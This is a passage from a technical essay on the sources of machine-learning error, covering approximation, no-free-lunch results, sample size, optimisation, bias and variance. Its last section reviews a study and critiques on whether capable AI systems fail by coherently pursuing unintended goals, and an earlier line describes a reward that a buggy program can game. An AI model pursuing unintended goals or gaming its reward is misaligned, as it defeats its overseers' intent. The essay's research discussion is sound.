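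Perhaps many functions at least have a model that comes close. To test this, choose a function by tossing a fair coin for every input. Any particular model, picked beforehand, will agree with about half the tosses. By a standard bound on coin tosses, the chance that it agrees with 60% or more is at most 2^(−0.029 × 2⁵⁰), or about 2^(−3.3 × 10¹³). The chance that at least one model does so is no greater than the sum of the chances for all of them (the "union bound"), which is

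2^(1.6 × 10¹³) × 2^(−3.3 × 10¹³) = 2^(−1.7 × 10¹³)

This is effectively zero. The same calculation shows that, for almost every such function, the model can match at most about 57% of the answers, while guessing matches 50%. Each input has one fixed answer, so the irreducible error is zero and the approximation error exceeds 40%. Training on all 2⁵⁰ inputs would not reduce this error. A larger model would, but storing the whole function would take about 70 trillion parameters, and each additional bit of input would double that number.

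The argument has to count bits rather than parameters, since one parameter with unlimited digits could select any function from a list. It applies to any model design and any method of computing the answer, including long chains of intermediate steps, as long as the weights and the input determine the result. If the model can look things up in a database, the bits in the database count too.

But unlike a series of coin tosses, the functions people want models to learn usually follow rules much shorter than a table of all their values. For example, a one-line program can compute whether a 50-bit input contains an odd number of ones, although a table of that function would have 2⁵⁰ entries. The counting argument gives no reason to think that such a function is hard to represent.

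Some useful targets contain arbitrary facts, and each takes up space. A random ten-digit telephone number carries about 33 bits, so a trillion 16-bit parameters could hold at most about 480 billion of them, or about sixty for every person alive. A model of this size that gets a telephone number wrong is therefore unlikely to have reached the theoretical limit of its storage, although training may use that storage inefficiently.

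### Targets a model can match exactly

Classification is easier to get exactly right than x². A classifier usually scores each possible answer and picks the highest, so its answers can be exactly right even when its scores are only approximate. Cybenko mentions Nils Nilsson's older result that a network with one hidden layer can divide any finite set of points into any two groups. Such a network can therefore compute any yes-or-no function with finitely many possible inputs exactly, if it is large enough.

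Modular addition shows how much this error depends on the model's design. It works like a clock, so with 12 as the modulus, 9 + 5 is 2. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that two hidden units are enough to add any number of terms without error if the activation is a sine and the units have a bias. If S is the ordinary sum and p the modulus, the two units can compute the sine and cosine of 2πS/p, which repeat whenever S increases by p and so locate the sum on the clock face. The output layer can combine them into cos(2π(S − q)/p) for each candidate answer q, which is highest when q is correct.

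ReLU is not periodic, and the paper proves that the width of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases must grow in proportion to the number of terms. No such network is exact for two different numbers of terms unless both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by p.

A network can also match a whole program exactly. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) connects a small network, the controller, to a grid of symbols that can grow without limit. At each step the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. Its memory is a list of numbers, which is multiplied at each step by a matrix that depends on the symbol just read. A program with d internal states can be turned into such a controller by giving the memory d entries, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the others, and using matrices that move the 1 to the next state. Multiplying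 zeros and ones causes no rounding error, so the match is exact even at low precision.

Papazov and colleagues also trained controllers from scratch. For binary addition, they used 25 records of a hand-written program adding numbers of at most three digits. Each record contained the symbols the program read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal states. The controller made no errors in tests on numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tried. Another controller, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 records to run other programs, including five that were not used in training.

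No finite test can establish that a model is right on every input. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, could add random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training set. Later tests found that it failed when a carry had to pass through many digits, which rarely happens with random numbers. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a table of states and transitions from each of several trained controllers and proved that the tables carry out the intended procedure on inputs of any length. The proof applies to the trained networks themselves only under further assumptions, which the researchers support with experiments.

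Transformers, the design behind current language models, have not done as well at this. According to Papazov and colleagues, even with special input formats and written intermediate steps, transformers trained on arithmetic extend to numbers only two to seven times longer than those in training, and their accuracy falls quickly beyond that. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) adds that a transformer with finite precision cannot, even in principle, learn every algorithm exactly. The restriction applies to algorithms that need more memory as the input grows, so it does not rule out tasks like deciding whether the number of ones is odd, which needs a single bit of memory. A model that can write to unlimited external memory can avoid the restriction.

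### Where approximation error is unavoidable

When a target takes continuous values, a model has approximation error at every finite size if its building blocks have the wrong form, as straight pieces do for a curve. Language models have a mild version of this problem because they turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which in exact arithmetic never outputs zero. If some words could never come next in a text, the model still gives them a little probability. When that probability totals one in a million, it adds about 0.0000014 bits to the log loss. A larger model or more extreme scores can make such errors arbitrarily small, so they rarely matter in practice.

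When a target has finitely many inputs, approximation error is unavoidable only in models below a certain size, which depends on how far rules can compress the target. A model needs tens of trillions of parameters to reproduce a random coin toss for every 50-bit input, but only two sine units to compute modular addition.

Targets with inputs of unlimited length are different. Adding two numbers digit by digit from the right requires only the memory of one carry, so a fixed model that receives the digits in that order can add numbers of any length. Multiplication requires a memory that grows with the numbers. Every model with a fixed memory and no outside store must therefore fail on some multiplications, and a larger model only moves the failures to longer numbers. (If no program at all can compute the target, even an unlimited store won't help.)

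Even when the class contains the target, training still has to find it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learning algorithm can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone, so Papazov and colleagues gave their controllers a record of every step.

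## Error from finite data, imperfect optimisation and a wrong training target

Most training sets contain only inputs and outputs, without the intermediate steps that Papazov and colleagues supplied, and many functions fit any such set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸, or 256, functions that label each kind tasty or not tasty. Someone who has tasted six kinds has ruled out all but four of these functions. The four fit the tastings equally well and cover every possible pair of answers for the two untasted kinds. Whatever the learner predicts for those two kinds, it is right about both under one of the four functions, right about only one under two of them, and wrong about both under the other.

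### The no-free-lunch theorems

If the four functions are equally likely, any method of prediction has an expected error of one half on the untasted kinds. Wolpert (1996) proved more generally, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, that if all yes-or-no targets count equally, then for every learning algorithm and every training set that omits some inputs, the average error on the omitted inputs is one half. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that with k possible answers the average error is 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten answers.

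Loosely speaking, any algorithm therefore beats any other on as many targets as it loses on. Cross-validation, which chooses the method that did best on held-out examples, has no overall advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that did worst. This result depends on the 0-or-1 loss, and Wolpert notes that squared loss does allow distinctions between algorithms. For example, if 0 and 1 are equally likely, answering one half has a squared loss of 1/4, while answering 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 1/2. An algorithm that answers one half therefore does better, although the training data still don't help.

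Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, which the straight-line example led up to, concerns individual distributions rather than an average over targets. For every algorithm, there is a distribution on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of a risk of 1/8 or more. Some other algorithm succeeds on that distribution, even if it's only one that ignores the data and always returns the right function.

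The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and all the ways of labelling them. A sample of m examples leaves at least m inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. The algorithm receives the same training set under both, so it returns the same model, which is wrong at that input under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the model is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, and so on at least a quarter of all inputs. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. For that labelling, the risk is 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7, because if that probability p were smaller, the average risk over training samples would be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is less than a quarter. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since written the proof in a form that a computer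 can check.

The lower bound on error rises as the number of inputs grows. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* gives an average error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k) on the worst distribution when there are k times as many inputs as training examples. With 50-bit inputs and a trillion examples, k is about 1,100 and the bound is 0.4996, so even a model large enough to store every answer would do little better than guessing on that distribution.

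### Why learning works anyway

Counting all targets equally assumes that each unseen label is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the training labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object that Wolpert's average describes a world in which learning is impossible from the start. Wolpert never claimed that the real world is like that, but he argued that people who expect their algorithm to do better must justify their belief that the world suits it, since just as many distributions over targets would favour a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving equal weight to all those distributions makes the same assumption about distributions that he first made about targets, and that Wolpert has to justify it. I think they are right. Their objection does not apply to the textbook version, which needs no average over targets.

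They also point out that many standard methods need more than data. Least squares, for example, needs someone to choose a function class first, such as lines or quadratics, and its guarantee is relative to the best function in that class. Given the class, there are good reasons to minimise the training loss rather than maximise it. Whether the class suits the problem is a separate and partly empirical question.

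Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether the labels in real datasets are random by trying to compress them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has a probability of at most 2^(1−k) of being compressible by k bits, so chance would almost never produce a saving of even 100 bits. They trained networks on tables of data and collections of images, then used the networks' predictions to encode the labels. For most of the datasets, the encoding was much shorter than a plain list of the labels, even after they counted the bits needed to describe the network, so those labels were clearly not random.

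Researchers also reshaped tables, including one on airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Because the trained networks were simple, the researchers could prove error bounds that accounted for most of their performance. Even before training, language models with random weights favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. This preference for simplicity helps explain how one kind of network can learn so many tasks. However, people usually collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets are not a neutral sample of problems. A preference for simple functions also causes errors. For example, if someone has tried six of eight kinds of oatmeal and all were bad, the simplest guess is that the other two are bad as well, but one of them may be good.

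### How much data a lower error costs

Suppose now that the function class contains the target. The newcomer to the island grades each papaya's colour and softness from 1 to 100 and considers only rectangular rules, which set a lowest and a highest grade for each feature. There are 5,050², or about 25.5 million, such rules. One of them is right about every papaya, and the newcomer picks any rule that fits all the papayas tasted so far.

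A rule with a risk above e fits one random papaya with a probability below 1 − e, and m of them with a probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). By the union bound, the chance that any such rule fits the whole sample is at most |H|exp(−em), where |H| is the number of rules in the class. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / e

examples. For the papayas, and a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 21.7. A risk of at most 10% therefore takes 217 papayas, 1% takes about 2,170, and 0.1% takes about 21,700. Each tenfold reduction in error costs ten times the data, and the formula never promises an error of zero.

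Zero error is still possible. If the 10,000 combinations of grades are equally common, two different rules disagree on at least one papaya in 10,000, so a rule with a lower risk than that must be perfect. About 217,000 papayas are enough to learn such a rule, and by then the newcomer has almost certainly tasted every combination. But someone who doesn't know how rare the rarest combination is cannot tell when the error has reached zero.

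If the class does not contain the target, or the labels are noisy, *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a sufficient sample size of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/e², where e is only the gap in error between the chosen rule and the best rule in the class. A gap of 10% takes about 4,500 papayas and a gap of 1% takes about 447,000, so a tenfold reduction now requires a hundred times as much data. The gap can shrink faster with squared loss. In the straight-line example, it fell in proportion to 1/n even though the class did not contain the target.

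Bounds based on the number of functions in a class are far too pessimistic for large networks. With a trillion 16-bit parameters, ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹³, so if the class contains the target, the formula shows that about 10¹⁵ examples are enough to reach an error of 1%, but not that fewer would fail. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that depends on the compressed length of the trained model. If that model compresses to a million bits and was trained on 100 million examples, its risk exceeds its training error by at most 0.059, with 99% confidence. A trillion-parameter model that compresses well may therefore need much less data than its size suggests.

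### Smooth functions of many inputs

There are infinitely many smooth functions, so one cannot count them, but a different argument gives the cost of learning one from noisy outcomes. As in the approximation of smooth functions by polynomials, divide the space of d inputs into cells of width w and fit a polynomial in each. If the target has s derivatives, the squared misfit inside a cell is about w^(2s). Each cell holds about nw^d of the n examples, so the noise adds a squared error of about 1/(nw^d). Narrower cells reduce the misfit but leave fewer examples in each cell. The two errors balance when w is about n^(−1/(2s+d)), and both are then about

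n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this rate is optimal under certain regularity conditions. Such rates are called minimax because they describe the method that does best on the hardest function in the class. With two derivatives and ten inputs, the exponent is −2/7, so halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data (2^3.5).

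| Inputs | Derivatives | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 2 | 11 times |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 2 | 67 million times |

If smoothness were the only regularity in images, the last row implies that learning from them would be hopeless. Networks do learn from images, which suggests that the targets have other structure. For instance, a function of 100 inputs that depends on only three of them can be learned at nearly the rate for three inputs, provided the method identifies which three.

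### Optimisation error

So far we have assumed that the learner finds a function that fits the data as well as possible. For neural networks, no formula gives this function, so the usual method is to search for it by gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out how the training loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

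The straight line shows why optimisation can be slow. The loss curves about 19 times as sharply along one combination of slope and intercept as along another. With a step size that reaches the minimum in the steep direction in one step, each step covers only about 5% of the remaining distance in the shallow direction. Steps more than twice as long would overshoot the minimum in the steep direction by more each time. If the search starts from the line y = 0 and has plentiful data, the optimisation error is about 0.055 after one step, 0.0003 after 50 steps and 0.0000014 after 100.

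With only 100 training points, the estimation error was also about 0.0003, so steps beyond the first 50 or so would bring little improvement. The computing time might be better used on more examples, as Bottou and Bousquet argued. If every step uses the whole training set once, the time needed to process 50,000 examples, counting repeats, allows 500 steps on 100 points or 50 steps on 1,000 points.

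| Training points | Steps | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.00034 | practically 0 | 0.00034 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.00007 | 0.000001 | 0.00007 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.00033 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.000007 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

These figures assume that the loss has the same curvature on the sample as on the whole distribution, which is only roughly true for small samples. Whatever the exact figures, the learner with 100 points wastes most of its steps, and the learner with 5,000 points has hardly begun to fit them.

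The line's loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent with a suitable step size will approach it. A neural network's loss can have flat regions and dips that are not the lowest. For example, if a ReLU unit's weighted sum is clearly negative for every training example, a small change to the unit's weights does not change the loss, so gradient descent never changes them. The network then behaves as if it had one unit fewer.

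The error from imperfect optimisation is hard to measure because nobody knows the network's best possible fit to the data. If other weights for the same network give a lower training loss, training certainly stopped short of the best fit. But it may have stopped short even if nobody has found better weights.

### Targets that are easy to compute but hard to learn

In the worst case, almost all of a model's error is optimisation error and no practical search can reduce it. Learning a pseudorandom function, a tool from cryptography, is an example. A secret key selects the function from a family, and anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length) can distinguish the function's outputs from those of a random function, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

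Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, explain that a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a pseudorandom function. A family with 128-bit keys has 2¹²⁸ members, so ln|H| is about 89. By the formula for finite classes, about 9,300 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 99% confidence. The learner must then find a key that fits those examples, but there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a computer testing a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

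A cleverer method cannot avoid the search, because no efficient learner can reliably predict a pseudorandom function's yes-or-no answers on new inputs. If one could, we could train it on answers from an unknown source and test it on a fresh input. It would usually be right if the source were pseudorandom, but right only half the time if the source were truly random, because the new answer would be unrelated to the earlier ones. Repeating the test would tell the two sources apart, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do.

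The irreducible error is zero here, because the function gives one fixed answer for each input. A class with one function for every key has no approximation error either, and 9,300 examples reduce its estimation error to 1% or less. An efficient learner still errs about half the time because the limit is computational, and more examples don't remove it. Bogdanov and Rosen quote Alan Turing describing his small program at Manchester, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones.

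*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that the output of pseudorandom number generators has nearly the maximum possible entropy for an observer limited to polynomial time. Such an observer cannot distinguish the output from random data, so a persistent error rate of one half doesn't prove that the outcomes are random.

Much simpler targets can be just as hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), use public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each gives her an example of the decryption function, whose input is the encrypted message and whose output is the original. If she could learn that function efficiently, she could read other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant call the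 learning problem "fair" because a small circuit computes the function, whereas a random table of answers has no short description to find.

They then looked for the simplest classes that can contain such a function. An efficient learner for logical formulae, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) or simplified neural networks with a fixed number of layers could break RSA encryption. This holds even if the learner is only slightly better than guessing, whatever form its predictor takes. A later result by Naor and Reingold, described in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), shows that if factoring certain large numbers is hard enough, no efficient learner can learn all circuits with five layers of majority votes, even when the inputs are evenly distributed and the learner can choose its questions freely.

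Language models that write out intermediate steps face the same obstacle in theory. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concerns models in which a single unit with a yes-or-no output produces symbols one at a time, each from the symbols before it. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such models from their inputs and final answers alone. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and Bogdanov and Rosen note that pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists, although most of cryptography relies on them.

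The theorems also don't establish whether problems that arise in practice are hard. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, they show that some assumption about the data is necessary, but they don't show that practical networks cannot learn. Few natural processes follow rules that are as hard to infer from data as a cipher's. Even when the problem is a cipher, changing the inputs may solve it, because a model that receives the key along with the message only has to carry out a short, known procedure.

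### Errors in the training target

A model can also learn its training target perfectly and still be wrong if the labels differ consistently from what its builders intended. For example, the labellers for a spam filter might mark every newsletter as spam, although the users want their newsletters. If newsletters make up 5% of the mail and all other labels are right, a filter that reproduces the labels exactly has zero error on any test set labelled the same way, but misclassifies 5% of the users' mail.

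If the labellers instead flip 5% of the labels at random, a learner with enough data still finds the right rule, as with the careless clerk's labels. Its measured error is 5%, although its true error is zero. The test score therefore overstates this filter's error and understates the other filter's, so the worse filter scores better.

Repeated measurement separates the two kinds of error in the same way. Suppose a hospital scale reads 50 grams too heavy on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 100 grams. A single weighing has an expected squared error of 100² + 50², or 12,500. Averaging 100 weighings reduces this to 100 + 2,500, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 1 + 2,500. A model trained on this scale's readings to predict birth weight will learn to predict 50 grams too much, and data from more babies will reduce the random error in its predictions but not the 50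 grams.

This error can be added to the four-part division of risk. Let b′ be the best possible predictor of the recorded labels, b the best possible predictor of the intended ones, and R the risk measured against the intended ones. Then

R(m) = R(b) + (R(b′) − R(b)) + (R(m) − R(b′))

In the newsletter example, R(b) is zero and the middle term is 5%. This 5% is part of the reducible error, but a larger model, more data and a longer search don't change it. They affect only the last term, which can be negative. For example, a partly trained filter that treats newsletters like ordinary mail and makes a few other mistakes might have a true error of 2%. Training it until it matched the labels perfectly would raise its true error to 5%.

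The loss function can be wrong even when every label is right. Suppose losing a real email is ten times as bad as letting one spam message through, but the builders of a spam filter train it with the 0-or-1 loss, which counts both mistakes equally. The best predictor under that loss blocks any message that is more likely than not to be spam. If the harm of letting one spam message through is 1, then for a message with an 80% chance of being spam, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from blocking it and 0.8 from delivering it. The filter should block a message only if the chance of spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. More data would improve the filter's estimates of these chances but leave its threshold at one half.

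Reinforcement learning replaces labels with a score called the reward, which can also be a wrong target. Suppose a programming model is rewarded for passing a set of tests, none of which includes an empty list. A program that crashes only on empty lists then gets the same reward as one that always works, so further training with those tests does not favour the working program.

Finding such errors requires comparing the labels or rewards with a source that doesn't share the mistake. In the spam example, a random sample of 100 emails has a 99.4% chance of including at least one newsletter, so asking the users about those emails would probably expose the problem. The original labellers would miss it even if they checked a million emails, because they would be following the same old instructions.

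## Bias and variance: which errors repeat and which vary

Part of a trained model's error, called bias, repeats each time the model is retrained on a new sample of data, and the rest, called variance, changes with the sample. Under squared loss, the error is exactly the sum of these two parts. Brown and Ali credit Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat with introducing this split to machine learning in 1992.

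### The squared-loss identity

Suppose somebody trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of the same size. At a given input, let f be the prediction of one of these models, f̄ the average prediction over all the training runs, and μ the average outcome, which is the best possible prediction. A new outcome Y differs from the prediction by

Y − f = (Y − μ) + (μ − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

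Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms:

(Y − f)² = (Y − μ)² + (μ − f̄)² + (f̄ − f)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − f̄) + 2(μ − f̄)(f̄ − f) + 2(Y − μ)(f̄ − f)

Now take the average over outcomes and training runs. The first cross term vanishes because μ − f̄ is a fixed number and Y − μ averages to zero. The second vanishes because f̄ − f averages to zero over the training runs. In the third, the new outcome is independent of the training sample, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is zero. This leaves

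E(Y − f)² = E(Y − μ)² + (μ − f̄)² + E(f̄ − f)²

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Averaging each over the inputs gives the same equation for the expected risk, with the irreducible error as the noise term. The identity holds only for new cases. On the training examples, the third cross term does not vanish, because the model was fitted to those outcomes.

For the straight lines fitted to 100 noisy points on the curve x², the squared bias is about 0.0056 and the variance is about 0.0003. The bias is not zero because the average of many fitted lines is still a straight line, which can't match the curve.

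### Other losses

The same kind of split exists for a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex function φ, and the loss for predicting f when the outcome is y is

φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

This is the height of φ at y above the tangent at f. If φ is the square, it equals (y − f)². Log loss also belongs to the family, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction.

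The central prediction, which replaces f̄, depends on the loss. For log loss, it is the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each answer, rescaled so that the results add up to one. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.745, but the central prediction is about 0.91. It is higher because the first model gave "no" only 0.01, and a value that small pulls the geometric mean for "no" down sharply.

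The 0-or-1 loss has no such split, because variation can either cause errors or prevent them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. Its most common answer is right, so variation adds 40 percentage points of error. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, its most common answer is wrong. It would always be wrong without variation, so variation removes 40 percentage points of error. Several researchers have proposed decompositions for this loss, but each involves some compromise, and Brown and Ali say that the exact conditions under which a loss can be split are an open question.

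### Why bias is not approximation error

Brown and Ali show that bias can differ from approximation error, and variance from estimation error, although many textbooks and papers equate them. For straight lines fitted by least squares, the two quantities in each pair are equal apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

As before, let b be the best possible predictor, g the best function in the class, h the best fit to the training sample and m the model that training returned. Let f̄ now stand for the function that gives the average prediction of m at every input. For any Bregman divergence, with the matching central prediction as f̄, their theorem states that

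bias = (R(g) − R(b)) + (R(f̄) − R(g))

variance = E(R(m) − R(h)) + E(R(h) − R(f̄))

"Bias" here means the whole bias term, which under squared loss is the squared bias. The first bracket in the upper line is the approximation error, and the second is what Brown and Ali call the estimation bias. The variance consists of the average optimisation error and the "estimation variance". Estimation error therefore contributes to both bias and variance.

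The proof is short under squared loss. In the first line, R(g) cancels, leaving R(f̄) − R(b). This difference is the average squared distance between f̄ and b, because the risk of any fixed function exceeds the irreducible error by its average squared distance from b. In the second line, R(h) cancels, leaving the amount by which a single model's risk exceeds the average model's.

The estimation bias can be negative, because the average of many models need not belong to the class. Suppose a room is at exactly 20.5 degrees, and a model estimates the temperature from noisy readings but can output only whole degrees. Half of the training samples average above 20.5 and produce an estimate of 21, and the other half produce 20. The average estimate is 20.5, so the bias is zero. Every model is off by half a degree, a squared error of 0.25, and no function in the class does better, so the approximation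 error is 0.25. The estimation bias is therefore −0.25, and the variance is 0.25.

Brown and Ali observe this in decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions and give one answer for each. In an experiment on artificial data, the bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep, but the approximation error did not. Zero bias therefore did not prove that the trees could represent the target. This cannot happen with straight lines, because an average of lines is itself a line.

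Estimation variance must also offset any negative estimation bias. The average estimation error is the sum of the two and cannot be negative, so when the bias is negative, the variance must be at least as large as the bias's magnitude.

### Double descent

In the traditional account, a larger model has less bias and more variance, so the risk first falls with size and then rises. The advice was therefore to choose the size at which the risk is lowest in this account. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, 2019) showed that the risk can fall again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent. The risk peaks near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, then falls, sometimes to a lower level than before.

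A linear model is enough to produce it. Suppose each outcome is a weighted sum of 200 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, with no noise. The squared weights add up to 1, with ten strong features contributing 0.02 each and the other 190 sharing the remaining 0.8 equally. We fit the weights to 100 examples by least squares, using the strong features first and then adding weak ones. With more than 100 features, infinitely many settings fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

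| Features used | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 90 | 0.46 | 4.63 | 5.09 |
| 110 | 0.38 | 4.26 | 4.65 |
| 150 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These figures come from exact formulas for normally distributed features. With k features and n examples, and k below n − 1, the variance is k/(n − k − 1) times the contribution of the omitted features, which act like noise because the model has no access to them. As k approaches n, the model has barely enough freedom to match every example, and fitting the noise takes huge weights. At 200 features, many different fits match the examples exactly, and the fit with the smallest weights overall needs only moderate ones.

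The bias falls all the way down the table, while the variance rises and then falls. Brown and Ali reproduce this pattern from a 2020 study of neural networks by Zitong Yang and colleagues. Brown and Ali add that models that fit their data exactly have an optimisation error close to zero, so the peak must come mainly from the estimation variance.

More data can also make such a model worse, an effect that Preetum Nakkiran described for linear regression in 2019. With 110 of the features in the example, the risk is 1.04 after training on 50 data points, 4.65 after 100 and 0.43 after 1,000. The best penalty on large weights keeps the risk at or below 1.00 for any amount of data, because an extreme penalty sets every weight to zero, which gives a risk of 1.00.

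Noise, squared bias and variance still add up to the expected risk, but the assumption that variance always grows with model size was wrong. Researchers still disagree about how much of the old trade-off remains. They also have no agreed explanation of why large networks that can fit even random labels do well on new cases when the labels are real.

### Many answers from one model

Training a large language model many times to measure its variance would be extremely expensive. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead took trained models and asked each one the same questions repeatedly. They wanted to know whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by acting inconsistently, like a "hot mess". To measure this, they divided the total variance over a set of questions by the total error and called the ratio "error-incoherence".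 It is 0 when every error is the same each time, and 1 when the central answer to every question is right and all of the error is scatter around it.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about how a model would respond to safety-relevant situations such as being disconnected. Each model usually gave at least 30 answers per question. On GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, with three answers for each set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as the randomness in how language models choose words. The main results for multiple-choice questions use log loss. For software, the error is the squared shortfall on each unit test, an automatic check of the code.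 Open-ended safety answers had no target, so the researchers converted them into lists of numbers and measured only how much they varied.

On all the main tasks, the ratio rose with the average length of the model's reasoning on a question. Because models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher ratio but similar accuracy. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly lowered the ratio for every model except Sonnet 4.

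Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had a lower ratio on easy MMLU questions but a higher one on the hardest, although the increase was noisy. The ratio on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers got larger. But these models always chose the most probable next symbol, so running one again from the same starting point would reproduce its path and its error exactly. The variance in this experiment is therefore the spread over 4,096 starting points.

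### What the ratio can predict

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the ratio doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, although it may pursue its goals very effectively.

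In the discussion of that post, one member of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and the team revised its blog post. Team members still maintained that RobertM's imagined model would be in a better position than one with mostly bias, because its unintended behaviour would differ from one copy to the next. This is reasonable as a claim about the errors that occur, but it doesn't address how much harm a few of them could do.

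The trend with size has a more technical problem. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that the ratio tends to rise with accuracy. In the standard multiple-choice format, each answer is a single letter, which the calculation treats as a probability of almost 1 for that letter and almost 0 for the rest. The geometric mean of such answers assigns nearly all the probability to the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is practically zero and all of the error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

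For example, suppose a weak model gives the same wrong answers to 50 of 100 questions every time and answers the other 50 correctly 80% of the time. Overall, 60% of its answers are wrong and 10% differ from its usual answer, so the ratio is about one sixth. A stronger model answers every question correctly 95% of the time. The 5% of its answers that are wrong are also the ones that differ from its usual answer, so its ratio is 1. The stronger model therefore counts as more incoherent, even though it is more accurate and more consistent.

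Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with squared loss, but that measure has the same property. If a program passes a unit test with probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to error is therefore p.

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The results on GPQA were similar. The new measures describe how much a model varies, rather than what share of its error is variance, so they don't contradict the original ratio. Larger models varied less, but variance could still make up a larger share of their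 remaining error because they had stopped making many of the consistent errors. A larger share is therefore weak evidence that capable models become erratic.

Two other lines of evidence on size add little. One is the imitation of an optimiser, where the variance does not come from repetition. The other is an opinion survey in which separate groups ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. It had 15 participants, including those who only drew up the lists.

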